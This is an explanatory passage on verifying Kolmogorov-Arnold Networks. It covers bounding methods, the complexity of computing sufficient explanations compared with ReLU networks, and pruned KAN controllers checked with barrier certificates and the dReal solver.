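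Schwartz and colleagues aim for tighter bounds by replacing each edge function with connected straight-line segments. They track the largest error this causes and give more segments to the functions that affect the output most. An optimization program then finds the highest and lowest outputs of the simplified network, allowing for these errors. They tested the method on 13 KANs with 20 to about 22,000 parameters, using an average of five segments per function. For inputs within 0.1 of zero, their bounds were up to 32% narrower than interval bounds on ten networks and slightly wider on two.

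The bounds can still be loose. For a KAN with a single curve, they were 1.05 apart when the input could move by 0.01 and 1.33 apart when it could move by 0.1. Most of that gap seems to come from the approximation rather than the curve. Almost no setting could handle a network with 53,200 parameters within the limit of 1,000 seconds per problem.

In *Training and Verifying Robust Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Heiderich, Schumacher and Huber (2025) propose a different approach, which uses algebraic geometry to exploit the polynomial pieces that make up splines. They say it needs further research.

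### Are KANs as hard as ordinary networks?

None of these studies proves how hard it is to compute sufficient explanations for KANs, but one can infer an answer from the results for ordinary networks. In a ReLU network, a unit computes max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b) and passes it on with a weight v. A KAN can do the same with straight lines as inner functions and v · max(0, s) as the outer function, where s is the hidden sum. Any ReLU network is therefore a KAN with one simple curve per connection, provided that the edge functions may have kinks. Verifying such KANs and finding their smallest sufficient explanations are thus at least as hard in the worst case as they are for ReLU networks.

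The maximum-cut argument also covers cubic splines, which normally have no kinks. A hidden node can compute each term −(xᵢ − xⱼ)² by forming the sum xᵢ − xⱼ and applying the outer function −s², so a KAN with one hidden layer can encode the maximum-cut problem using only straight lines and parabolas. This still holds when inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, because the score is lowest when each input is at one end of its range. Checking whether a set of inputs is sufficient is therefore coNP-hard for spline KANs in general.

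Explanations with proof are also not much harder to compute for KANs than for ordinary networks. Schwartz and colleagues show that any continuous curve made of straight segments is a weighted sum of ReLU units. For smoother curves, *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) converts a spline KAN into a network whose units output a power of max(0, z). The network's parameter count grows at most quadratically with the KAN's.

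Explanations can be much easier to compute with proof for small KANs. If a KAN has one hidden node and an increasing outer function, its prediction is positive exactly when the hidden sum is above some threshold, so the sorting method for GAMs works unchanged on the inner curves. If the outer function rises and falls, the hidden sum may become either too low or too high to preserve the prediction. Each input's worst-case drop and worst-case rise then both matter, and sorting the inputs by one may give the wrong order for the other.

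Pruning can also make verification practical. In *Formal Synthesis of Safe Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2025) train one KAN to control a system, such as an inverted pendulum, and another to separate safe states from unsafe ones. They prune both networks, convert them into formulas, and use the solver dReal to search for states that would break the safety guarantee. If it finds one, they add nearby points to the training data and try again.

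The method succeeded on eight systems with two to nine variables. The solver needed between 0.13 and 46 seconds per system, while training took up to 43 minutes. Of two tools based on ordinary neural networks, one solved only three systems within an hour and the other solved only one, but both had to use as few layers and nodes as the KANs, which may have put them at a disadvantage. The proofs apply to the simplified formulas rather than the trained KANs, so an engineer should install the formulas in the controller.
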